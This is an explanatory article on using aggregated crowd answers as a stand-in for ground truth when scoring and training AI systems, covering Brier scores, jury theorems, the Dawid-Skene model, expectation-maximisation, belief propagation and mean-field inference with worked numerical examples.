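# Crowd Answers as a Substitute for Ground Truth in Evaluating and Training AI

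## When is a crowd's answer used in place of the truth?

Developers normally measure an AI system's accuracy, or train it to be more accurate, by comparing its output with correct answers. When nobody has the correct answer, they often ask many people or many models, combine their answers, and treat the result as if it were the truth. The correct answer may be unavailable because the event lies in the future, because the people able to check are too few or too expensive, or because people disagree about what would count as correct. The practice is called crowdsourcing or "the wisdom of crowds", among other names, and the first theorem on the subject dates from 1785.

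An *item* is a question or example that needs an answer, and a *worker* is any person or model whose answer is combined with others. The *crowd label* is the combined result, either a single answer or a probability for each possible answer. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to an item, whether or not anyone knows it. A *verified item* is one whose correct answer someone has established without relying on the crowd.

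The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which asks language models for the probabilities of future events. Its September 2025 round included the question "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The question came from Manifold, a website where users bet on future events. The benchmark's leaderboard updates every night, but the question may not resolve for years. Until such a question resolves, the model's score is the squared difference between its forecast and the website's crowd forecast from the day before, as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench*. After that, the score is based on what happened.

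Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.10 that somebody will land on Mars by the deadline, and the crowd's forecast yesterday was 0.04. The model's provisional score is (0.10 − 0.04)² = 0.0036. If nobody has landed by the deadline, the final score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If somebody has, it is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The final score is a *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It ranges from 0 to 1, lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

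Karger and colleagues justify the stopgap by noting that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. That is reassuring for a question with a week to run and much less so for one with years to go. (The benchmark has since added an adjustment for how hard each question is, so its published rankings no longer rest on raw Brier scores.)

Squaring the difference has a purpose. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p, and who reports f, expects a Brier score of

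p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when f = p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The absolute difference is not one, because someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

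### Why the truth is missing

In some cases, such as the Mars question, the outcome does not exist yet. These questions can stay open for a long time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) mentions ForecastBench questions that resolve as late as 31 December 2050. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast long-term risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could check accuracy on 38 near-term questions. For the rest, the forecasts were still the only answers available. If the forecasts are kept on record, their accuracy can be checked once the outcomes are known.

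For other items, the answer already exists but is expensive to check. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A specialist could determine what any one picture shows, but hiring specialists to label millions would be too expensive. A developer can usually afford to verify a few items, though, and test the crowd on those. This test isn't possible when no available expert can judge the answers.

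Other items have no single correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that an objective ground truth does not always exist in medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and artistic evaluation. If readers disagree about whether a film review is favourable, asking a thousand more gives a better estimate of how opinion is split, but it does not establish who is right. The theorems that support combining answers do not apply to these items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that they cover only decisions that are correct or incorrect by some outside standard.

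Whether a crowd's answer is used in place of the truth depends more on the question than on the field. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe medical imaging as a field where crowds have produced reliable results with little expert supervision. A surgeon could confirm whether a scan shows a broken bone, but may not be able to confirm how much pain the patient is in.

### Scoring and training

Developers use crowd labels to score a system, as in the Mars example, or as a training signal, the target toward which training pushes a model's output. ImageNet's labels served as the training signal for image classifiers, and crowdsourced judgements do so for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely.

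If a crowd label in a test is wrong, the model's score may be wrong too, but the evaluator can correct it once the truth is known, as ForecastBench does. An error in training data is harder to fix because it changes the model, and a developer who discovers it afterwards has to train again. Ibrahim and colleagues note that deep-learning systems fit themselves to the errors in noisy labels and then generalise poorly to new data. Some training methods therefore use every worker's raw answers instead of a combined crowd label, and estimate the workers' error patterns while the model learns.

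### Describing how workers err

The simplest description of a worker is a single number, *reliability*: the probability that the worker answers an item correctly. The simplest way to combine answers is *majority vote*, which takes the most frequent answer and counts all workers equally. Reliability hides something, though, since a worker may be good at recognising one kind of item and poor at another. A *confusion matrix* records this by giving the probability of each answer for each possible correct answer. Here is an invented one for a worker who looks for tumours in scans:

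| Worker's answer | When there is a tumour | When there is none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tumour" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "No tumour" | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each column adds up to 1. This worker rarely misses a tumour but raises many false alarms. The worker's reliability is 0.80 if half of the scans contain tumours, but falls to 0.72 if only a tenth do, although the worker has not changed.

Most methods for combining answers also assume *conditional independence*: once the correct answer to an item is given, one worker's answer tells nothing about another's. In symbols, if y is the correct answer and a₁, …, a_M are the answers of M workers,

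P(a₁, …, a_M | y) = P(a₁ | y) × … × P(a_M | y).

Workers' answers can still be related under conditional independence. Suppose two workers with the matrix above label a set of scans, half of which contain tumours. Before anyone answers, the probability that a scan contains a tumour is 0.5 (the *prior*). After the first worker answers "tumour", it rises to 0.75 (the *posterior*). The probability that the second worker will also answer "tumour" rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because both workers are responding to the same scan. Conditional independence rules out any further link between their answers. When a scan contains a tumour, each worker misses it with probability 0.1, so both should miss it in only one in a hundred such scans. If both miss it in one in twenty, the assumption is false.

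Anyone who knew every worker's confusion matrix could weight the answers accordingly. These matrices are unknown at the start, and without an answer key, one has to estimate them from the answers themselves. Majority vote skips this step, and Ibrahim and colleagues observe that it implicitly treats workers as equally reliable and statistically independent.

### Why combining can work

The best-known demonstration comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and its hide and innards were removed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median (middle) guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found small copying errors.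 In the corrected figures, the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,208 pounds, and the mean was 1,197, exactly the ox's true weight.

Half of the visitors missed by 35 pounds or more. The mean was much closer because guesses that were too high cancelled guesses that were too low. Wallis gives the standard deviation of the guesses, a measure of their spread, as about 62 pounds. If the visitors' errors were independent and not biased high or low, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 62/√787, or roughly 2 pounds. It took some luck for the mean to be exactly right, but not for it to be close.

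Galton's ox example is easy to overrate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) counts it among the anecdotes on which much of the evidence for crowd wisdom has relied. The paper also points out that a median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the guesses, because half of them lie on the other side of the median from the truth. Galton could tell that the crowd's answer was good because the show's organisers had a scale, so nobody needed that answer in place of the truth.

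A 1785 theorem by the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gives a more general reason for trusting a crowd. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

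With five workers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309.

The factors 5 and 10 count the ways of choosing which workers are right. The terms sum to 0.837, so five workers who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 83.7% of the time. With eleven such workers, the majority is correct 92.2% of the time, and with twenty-five, 98.3%. Accuracy rises far more slowly when workers are barely better than a coin toss. Twenty-five workers who are each right 55% of the time give a correct majority only 69.4% of the time.

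Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that one theorem covers both the ox and the jury. For a numerical question, the theorem assumes that each person has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. If the guesses are also independent given the truth and all follow the same distribution, the median becomes ever more likely to be exactly right as the group grows, even if individuals rarely guess the exact number.

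So combining answers depends on workers doing better than chance and making independent errors. Both conditions are stricter than they seem. A worker can do better than chance overall and still fail on one kind of item. If a tenth of the scans contain tumours, someone who always answers "no tumour" is right 90% of the time, but a majority vote among such workers will miss every tumour. This is why the usual modern version of the theorem, which assumes errors are independent only given the correct answer, also requires workers to be right more than half the time for each possible correct answer.

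Workers' judgements can be dependent even if the workers have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared influences such as the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, and even the same noise or heat in the room. One can try to restore independence by treating each combination of shared influences as a separate class of item. But in some of those classes the evidence will be misleading and most people will be wrong, so restoring independence tends to break the other condition. Dietrich and List call the assumptions of their own theorem "very unrealistic" and regard dependence and misleading situations as more serious problems than differences in skill.

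Failures of independence come in two degrees. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that workers make on the same items more often than expected under conditional independence, so each extra worker adds less information than an independent one would. *Systematic bias* is an error shared so widely that adding workers from the same crowd does not remove it. This would have happened in Plymouth if every visitor had guessed the weight of the living ox, forgetting to exclude the hide and innards.

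## How can workers' reliability be estimated without an answer key?

An evaluator without an answer key can still count how often each pair of workers gives the same answer. Good workers agree with one another more often than bad ones do. If workers' errors are conditionally independent given the true answer, the evaluator can work out each worker's reliability from these agreement rates alone.

### From agreement to reliability

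Take items with two possible answers, and two workers with reliabilities p and r that do not depend on which answer is correct. The workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement rate is

q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

Two workers who are right 90% and 80% of the time agree on 74% of items, because they are both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. But an evaluator who sees only the 74% cannot calculate each worker's accuracy, because one equation does not determine two unknowns. A perfect worker paired with one who is right 74% of the time would produce the same rate, as would two workers who are each right about 85% of the time.

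Adding a third worker gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, workers 1 and 3 on 66%, and workers 2 and 3 on 62%. The agreement equation is easier to solve in the form

2q − 1 = (2p − 1)(2r − 1).

Here 2p − 1 is a worker's *edge* over guessing, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Writing e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three edges,

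e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32, e₂e₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels e₂ and e₃ and leaves e₁² = 0.64. So e₁ is 0.8, which makes e₂ 0.6 and e₃ 0.4. The reliabilities are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) gives the same solution in terms of error rates.

The agreement rates come from a limited number of items, and the formula is sensitive to errors in them. In a sample of 100 items, workers 2 and 3 could easily agree on 57 instead of 62, which would give worker 1 an impossible estimated reliability of 1.02. Joglekar and colleagues therefore calculate confidence intervals. They simulated three workers labelling 100 items, with error rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, and their 50% intervals were about 0.07 wide on average. A 95% interval would be roughly three times as wide, too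 wide to distinguish a worker at 0.8 from one at 0.7.

Doctors may miss an illness more often than they raise a false alarm, so medical researchers usually want two error rates for each observer. Three observers are still enough, as *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out, but two are not. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each observer, plus the share of patients who are ill. Two observers supply only three numbers for five unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) showed that two tests can be enough if both are applied in two populations where the disease is not equally common, which gives six numbers for six unknowns.

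The solution for three workers is not unique, because 0.64 has two square roots. Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 also satisfy the equations, and they correspond to reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In general, swapping the correct answer to every item and replacing every reliability p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every pattern of answers unchanged. Collecting more answers therefore can't show which solution is correct, so the evaluator has to assume that the workers are mostly right.

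Joglekar and colleagues assume that each worker is right more often than chance. Bonald and Combes (2018), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, assume this only of the average worker, by a margin that shrinks as the number of workers grows. They need the margin because a lone good worker can't be identified from the answers. If one worker is perfect and the rest toss coins, every pair agrees half the time, whichever worker is the perfect one.

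Assuming that workers are right more often than not on average still allows for a few who are usually wrong. Someone who is right only 30% of the time will agree with workers who are right 90% and 80% of the time on 34% and 38% of items, respectively. The evaluator can notice this low agreement and reverse that worker's answers. Someone who copies a colleague is harder to catch, since copying raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

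### Weighting the votes

Once the evaluator knows the reliabilities, Bayes' rule determines how much each vote should count. Suppose that the two answers to an item are equally likely beforehand. A vote from a worker with reliability p multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Because errors are conditionally independent, the factors from different workers multiply, so their logarithms add up. Each worker's vote should therefore have the weight

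w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the log-odds that the worker is correct. The answer with the larger total wins. Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions.

A worker who is right 95% of the time has a weight of ln 19 = 2.94. A worker who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41, so two of them together have only 0.81. If the 95% worker says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 19/1.5², or about 8.4 to 1, for yes, although a majority vote would give no. It takes eight workers at 60% to outvote the one at 95%. A worker who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right less often has a negative weight.

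Weighting doesn't always change the answer. The workers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker workers have a combined weight of 2.23, slightly more than the best worker's, so the weighted vote agrees with the majority on every item. The weights are still useful for estimating how likely the majority is to be right, which is 99% when all three workers agree but only 51% when the best worker disagrees with the other two.

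A confusion matrix gives each of a worker's possible answers its own weight. In the earlier tumour example, the worker's answer "tumour" multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.9/0.3 = 3, while "no tumour" divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7, so "no tumour" is the stronger evidence.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for estimating confusion matrices without an answer key comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when nobody knew the true entry. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes their data, in which five anaesthetists graded 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same standard form for each patient, and one of them graded all the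 forms three times, several weeks apart.

The model has two sets of unknown parameters. One is the *prevalence* π(k) of each correct answer k, meaning the share of items for which k is correct. The other is a confusion matrix for each worker m, in which θₘ(j | k) is the probability of answering j when k is correct. The model assumes conditional independence, so the probability of all the answers to one item is

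Σₖ π(k) × θ₁(a₁ | k) × … × θ_M(a_M | k),

where a₁, …, a_M are the workers' answers. Multiplying this over all items gives the *likelihood*, and the aim is to find the parameters that make it as large as possible.

Doing this directly is difficult, but each half of the problem would be easy if the other were solved. Someone who knew the correct answers could fill in the confusion matrices by counting, and someone who knew the matrices could infer the answers by a weighted vote. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) alternates between the two:

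1. Start with a rough probability for each possible answer to each item, such as the share of workers who chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts and estimate the parameters. The estimate of θₘ(j | k) is the total probability of k over the items where worker m answered j, divided by the total probability of k over all the items that worker m answered. The estimate of π(k) is the average probability of k. (This is the maximisation step.)
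3. Use the new parameters to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item, which is proportional to π(k) × θ₁(a₁ | k) × … × θ_M(a_M | k). (This is the expectation step.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The three workers from before can illustrate this, with a single reliability for each worker in place of a matrix and with both answers equally common. In 100 typical items, they all agree on 51. Worker 3 is the odd one out on 23, worker 2 on 15 and worker 1 on 11. At the start, the majority's answer has a probability of 1 when the vote is unanimous and 2/3 when it is split. The expected number of items that worker 1 answered correctly is then

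51 + (23 × 2/3) + (15 × 2/3) + (11 × 1/3) = 80,

so the first estimate of worker 1's reliability is 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.79 for worker 2 and 0.76 for worker 3. With these reliabilities, the majority's answer has a probability of 0.82 when worker 3 disagrees, but only 0.74 when worker 1 does. Counting again with the new probabilities gives reliabilities of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.74. The sixth set of estimates is 0.88, 0.82 and 0.71, and the numbers then creep towards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Dawid and Skene themselves called the algorithm "slow but sure".

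No round of EM ever lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a *local maximum*, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting point. If the reliability estimates for the three workers all start at 0.2, the algorithm converges to the flipped solution of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they all start at 0.5, they never change. One remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, but this can't rule out the flipped solution, which has the same likelihood as the correct one.

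Starting from the workers' votes, as in step 1, normally leads to the solution in which the majority is mostly right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to *LLM judges* (language models that assess other models' output), chooses between the solutions afterwards by picking the one that agrees better with majority vote. Pullin and colleagues use a prior that assumes workers are somewhat accurate. All of these methods assume, without testing it, that the crowd is usually right.

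Pullin and colleagues refitted the model to the anaesthetists' grades and found that most errors were off by a single grade. For a patient whose true grade was 1, they estimated that the anaesthetist who graded three times would answer 1 with probability 0.86 and 2 with probability 0.10. The model was almost certain of most patients' grades, though it gave one patient a 61% chance of being a 2 and a 39% chance of being a 1. It may be more certain than it should be, because it counts one person's three gradings of the same form as independent evidence, and someone who misjudges a form once may well do so again.

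Confusion matrices also need a lot of data. In the anaesthetists' example, 63 free parameters had to be estimated from 315 grades. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, raises the same problem for LLM judges, because a test set of a few hundred items leaves only a few observations for each entry of the matrix. On a five-point scale, a judge's matrix has 20 free entries. Ahn replaces them with five numbers, one for how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality and four for where the judge draws the line between neighbouring ratings. Ahn proves that the Dawid-Skene model needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. The smaller model relies on ratings having an order, so it doesn't work for unordered categories such as kinds of animal.

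### Hard items and joint learning

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items with the same correct answer as equally difficult. When some are harder than others, workers' mistakes pile up on the hard ones, which violates conditional independence. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add difficulty to the model. In their version, known as GLAD, the log-odds that worker i labels item j correctly are

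αᵢ × βⱼ,

where αᵢ is the worker's ability and 1/βⱼ is the item's difficulty. On a very hard item, βⱼ is close to zero and everyone is reduced to guessing.

For any one item, βⱼ multiplies every worker's weight equally. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, difficulty affects how confident the model is but not which answer wins. It can still change the crowd label indirectly, by changing the estimates of ability. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 workers labelling 1,000 images. Everyone was right on the easy half. On the hard half, good workers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Over all the images, their reliabilities are 97.5% and 77%, so the Dawid-Skene model would give a good worker about three times the weight of a bad one. On the hard images, the only ones in dispute, the ratio should be about 18. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene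 and 11.2% for majority vote. (The paper says that good workers outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but the majority would then almost never be wrong. The reported errors fit the reverse ratio.)

The evidence from real workers is thinner. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 people on Mechanical Turk to tell smiles of enjoyment from social ones in 160 photographs, and used the labels of two certified experts as the truth. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs and majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Always answering "social" would have matched them on 64%. GLAD also can't represent a worker who is good at recognising one category and poor at another, as Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013) note in *Crowd Labeling*. Confusion matrices are designed to capture this difference.

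The methods so far use only the workers' answers. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) also uses the items themselves, by training a classifier while estimating the labels. In the expectation step, the classifier's prediction for each item replaces the prevalence, so it acts much like an additional worker's vote. The maximisation step retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities. The method can therefore label a scan as cancer because it resembles other cancerous scans, even if the radiologists are divided.

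Raykar and colleagues tested joint learning on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, using labels from two simulated expert radiologists and three simulated novices. They measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random cancerous region above a random harmless one. It was 0.913 for joint learning, 0.882 for training on majority votes and 0.915 for training on the biopsy results. The simulated radiologists erred exactly as the model assumes, which real ones do not. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their answers are correlated. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions in breast scans, joint learning scored 0.879, majority vote 0.828 and training on biopsy results 0.909, so the crowd labels recovered only part of what an answer key would have provided.

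## How does variational inference turn workers' answers into labels?

Expectation-maximisation makes one best estimate of each worker's reliability, then weights the votes as if that estimate were exact. This is risky when each worker has answered only a few items. A worker who gets four out of four items right may be nearly perfect, but someone who is right 70% of the time will also get all four right about one time in four. A fully Bayesian method averages over every reliability a worker might have. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so statisticians use *variational inference*, a family of methods that replace the exact posterior with a simpler approximation. Liu, Peng and Ihler (2012), in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, applied two such methods, belief propagation and mean field, to workers' answers.

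### One posterior for labels and reliabilities

In their basic model, each item has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and worker j has a single reliability pⱼ that is the same for every item. A prior density f(pⱼ) describes how common each reliability is in the crowd. Take any guess y at the full set of correct answers. If worker j answered nⱼ items, and cⱼ of those answers match the guess, the joint posterior is

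P(y, p | answers) ∝ Πⱼ f(pⱼ) × pⱼ^cⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^(nⱼ − cⱼ),

where Πⱼ means the product over all workers. To get the probability of an answer to one item, one has to integrate over every worker's reliability and add up every combination of answers to the other items. With 108 items there are 2¹⁰⁷ such combinations, or about 1.6 × 10³².

The integrals are the easy part because each worker's reliability appears in only one factor of the product. The usual prior is a *Beta distribution*, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). Liu and colleagues mostly use Beta(2, 1), which has density 2p and mean 2/3. Under this prior, workers are better than chance on average, but any reliability is possible.

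Integrating out a worker's reliability links all the items that worker labelled. If a worker has answered two items, then under the Beta(2, 1) prior both answers are right with probability 1/2, and the other three outcomes (only the first right, only the second right, neither right) have probability 1/6 each. The worker's chance of being right on the second item is initially 2/3, but it rises to 3/4 if the first answer is right and falls to 1/2 if it is wrong. The label of one item therefore affects how much the worker's vote counts on the other, even if the items are otherwise unrelated. Other workers link these items to further ones, so the enormous sum doesn't split into small independent pieces.

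### Belief propagation

*Belief propagation* treats the items and workers as points in a network, with a line between a worker and each item that the worker answered. Numbers called messages travel along the lines in both directions:

1. Each item sends each of its workers the probability of each answer, judging only by the other workers who labelled it.
2. Each worker sends each item a vote, weighted by how well the worker seems to have done on the other items.
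3. After enough rounds, each item multiplies the messages from all its workers to get the final probability of each answer.

In the second step, for the worker with two items, the vote on the second item multiplies the odds of the chosen label by 1 + 2r, where r is the probability, based on the other workers' answers, that this worker's first answer is right. The vote triples the odds if the first answer was certainly right, doubles them if it was equally likely to be right or wrong, and leaves them unchanged if it was certainly wrong.

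Each message leaves out whatever came from its recipient, so a worker's own opinion is not sent straight back to them as confirmation. Belief propagation gives the exact posterior if the network has no loops. Most real networks have loops, so the same evidence can return by a longer route and be counted twice. Computing the second step directly would also take twice as long with each extra item a worker answers. But a worker's factor in the posterior depends only on how many answers are right, not which ones, and Liu and colleagues use this to reduce the computation to roughly n(log n)² operations for a worker with n items.

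### Mean field

*Mean field* simplifies the posterior itself. It looks for the best approximation among distributions in which every label and every reliability is independent of all the others. "Best" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a Beta prior, the best distribution for each worker's reliability is also a Beta distribution, and the method alternates between two updates:

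- For each item, the probability of an answer is proportional to a product over the item's workers. A worker who gave that answer contributes exp(E[ln pⱼ]), and one who gave the other answer contributes exp(E[ln(1 − pⱼ)]), where E is the average over the worker's current Beta distribution.
- For each worker, the new distribution is Beta(α + Rⱼ, β + nⱼ − Rⱼ), where Rⱼ is the expected number of right answers, found by adding up the current probabilities of the answers the worker gave.

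Liu and colleagues also give an approximate version, which replaces the two exponentials with the mean reliability and 1 minus the mean. In their tests it made about as many errors as the full version. The mean reliability is

(Rⱼ + α) / (nⱼ + α + β).

Suppose workers A, B and C each answer the same four items. They all agree on two items, and C disagrees with A and B on the other two. Each answer's starting probability of being right is its vote share, which is 1 for a unanimous answer and, on a disputed item, 2/3 for the majority's answer and 1/3 for C's. A and B each have 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 3.33 expected right answers, so with the Beta(2, 1) prior, each has an estimated reliability of (3.33 + 2)/(4 + 3) = 0.762. C has 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2.67 expected right answers and an estimated reliability of (2.67 + 2)/(4 + 3) = 0.667.

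The second half of the round recalculates the labels. On a disputed item, A's and B's answers each multiply the odds of the majority's answer by 0.762/0.238 = 3.2, and C's answer divides them by 0.667/0.333 = 2. The odds are therefore 3.2² / 2 = 5.12 to 1, and the probability of the majority's answer rises from 0.667 to 0.837. The probability of a unanimous answer falls from 1 to 0.953, since three imperfect workers can all be wrong.

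This example is small enough to solve exactly because four items have only 16 possible sets of correct answers. The table compares the exact probability that the majority is right with each method's estimate once its numbers stop changing. All four rows use the Beta(2, 1) prior.

| Method | Disputed item | Unanimous item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.807 | 0.893 |
| Belief propagation | 0.840 | 0.909 |
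| Approximate mean field | 0.949 | 0.972 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the methods choose the same labels, but their confidence differs widely. The exact posterior allows for the possibility that C is the good worker and A and B are both bad. Mean field treats the workers' reliabilities as independent, so it can't represent "either A and B are good or C is." Each round raises the probability it assigns to the majority's answers, which raises the estimated reliability of A and B, and that raises the probability of their answers further.

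*Robust Deep Learning from Crowds with Belief Propagation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) found the same overconfidence in simulations with 1,000 items and 750 workers. Mean field pushed most label probabilities close to 0 or 1, while belief propagation spread them more evenly. The two methods were about equally accurate on average, but mean field's worst runs were much less accurate than belief propagation's. In those runs, mean field had estimated that a worker who answered a great many items at random was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

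### The difference from expectation-maximisation

With the same prior, expectation-maximisation estimates a worker's reliability as

(Rⱼ + α − 1) / (nⱼ + α + β − 2).

Expectation-maximisation uses the peak of the Beta distribution, where approximate mean field uses the mean. The rest of the algorithm is identical. With a Beta(2, 1) prior, expectation-maximisation in effect adds one right answer and no wrong ones to each worker's count, so an estimate can reach 1. In the four-item example, its first three estimates of A's reliability are 0.867, 0.972 and 0.999. Once the estimate is 1, it stays there, because any label that contradicts A has a probability of zero and all of A's answers therefore count as right. With a prior whose α is 1, such as Beta(1, 1), an estimate can get stuck at 0 in the same way. With Beta(2, 1), approximate mean field in effect adds two right answers and one wrong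 one, so A's estimate in the example can never go above 6/7, or 0.857.

Liu and colleagues call the difference between expectation-maximisation and approximate mean field "simple (perhaps trivial)". Expectation-maximisation with a Beta(3, 2) prior makes the same updates as approximate mean field with a Beta(2, 1) prior, so anyone already using expectation-maximisation can get the benefit by changing the prior.

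### Priors from majority vote to Karger-Oh-Shah

The prior also determines how much a worker's record on other items matters. If the prior assigns all workers the same known reliability, above one half, a worker's record carries no information and every vote has the same weight. Belief propagation then reduces to majority vote and stops after one round.

At the opposite extreme is a prior under which each worker is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. Liu and colleagues prove that belief propagation then becomes an algorithm that Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) published in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. The Karger-Oh-Shah algorithm codes answers as +1 and −1 and passes plain numbers between items and workers:

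- The message from an item to a worker is the sum of the other workers' answers to that item, each multiplied by that worker's current weight.
- The worker's weight for an item is the sum, over the worker's other items, of the worker's answer times the message from that item.

If all the weights start at 1, the first set of labels is the majority vote. Later rounds give more weight to workers who agree with the current labels and negative weight to those who disagree.

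The algorithm's guarantee applies when items are assigned to workers at random and the network contains few short loops. Karger, Oh and Shah measure a crowd's quality by q, the average of (2p − 1)², a worker's squared edge over guessing. To reach an error rate of ε, the algorithm needs a number of workers per item proportional to (1/q) × ln(1/ε). Even a method given every worker's reliability could reduce this number only by a constant factor. They also show that choosing each assignment based on earlier answers does not change this scaling, as long as the employer cannot identify good workers and rehire them.

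With few answers, however, the prior can lead the algorithm to the wrong labels. The prior is symmetric, so the flipped solution is as probable as the correct one, and the algorithm relies on its starting point near the majority vote to choose between them. In the four-item example, C disagreed with the others on two items and therefore appears to be always wrong. By the second update, C's vote on a unanimous item has a negative weight three times as large as A's positive one, so the algorithm rejects an answer that all three workers gave.

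*Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) gives a threshold above which Karger-Oh-Shah beats majority vote and below which it loses. With ℓ workers per item and r items per worker, the threshold is where (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) is about 1/q². If half the workers toss coins and the other half are right 90% of the time, q is 0.32 and 1/q² is about 9.8. With five items per worker, Karger-Oh-Shah then needs at least four workers per item to beat majority vote. An employer rarely knows q in advance and can't easily tell which side of the threshold a dataset is on.

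Belief propagation with the true prior avoids the dilemma. Ok and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of randomly assigned items, it is at least as accurate as both majority vote and Karger-Oh-Shah. If each item also has enough workers, no algorithm can label a larger share of items correctly. The proof requires the true distribution of workers' reliabilities, but in their experiments a version that estimated this distribution from the answers came close to the optimum after two rounds. In *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing and Regions of Sub-optimality*, Schmidt and Zdeborová (2018) studied the case where workers answer a large share of the items and found some conditions where message-passing algorithms fall short of the best possible accuracy.

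### Simulations and three real datasets

Liu and colleagues recommend a prior between the two extremes, and they tested Beta(2, 1) on simulated crowds labelling 1,000 items. With this prior, belief propagation and approximate mean field did almost as well as belief propagation given the true distribution of reliabilities, even when that distribution looked quite different from the prior. Symmetric priors did worse when each item had few workers, and belief propagation with such a prior often failed to converge. Expectation-maximisation with Beta(2, 1) was competitive in most settings but got worse as the share of workers who were usually wrong grew, probably because more of its estimates got stuck at an extreme.

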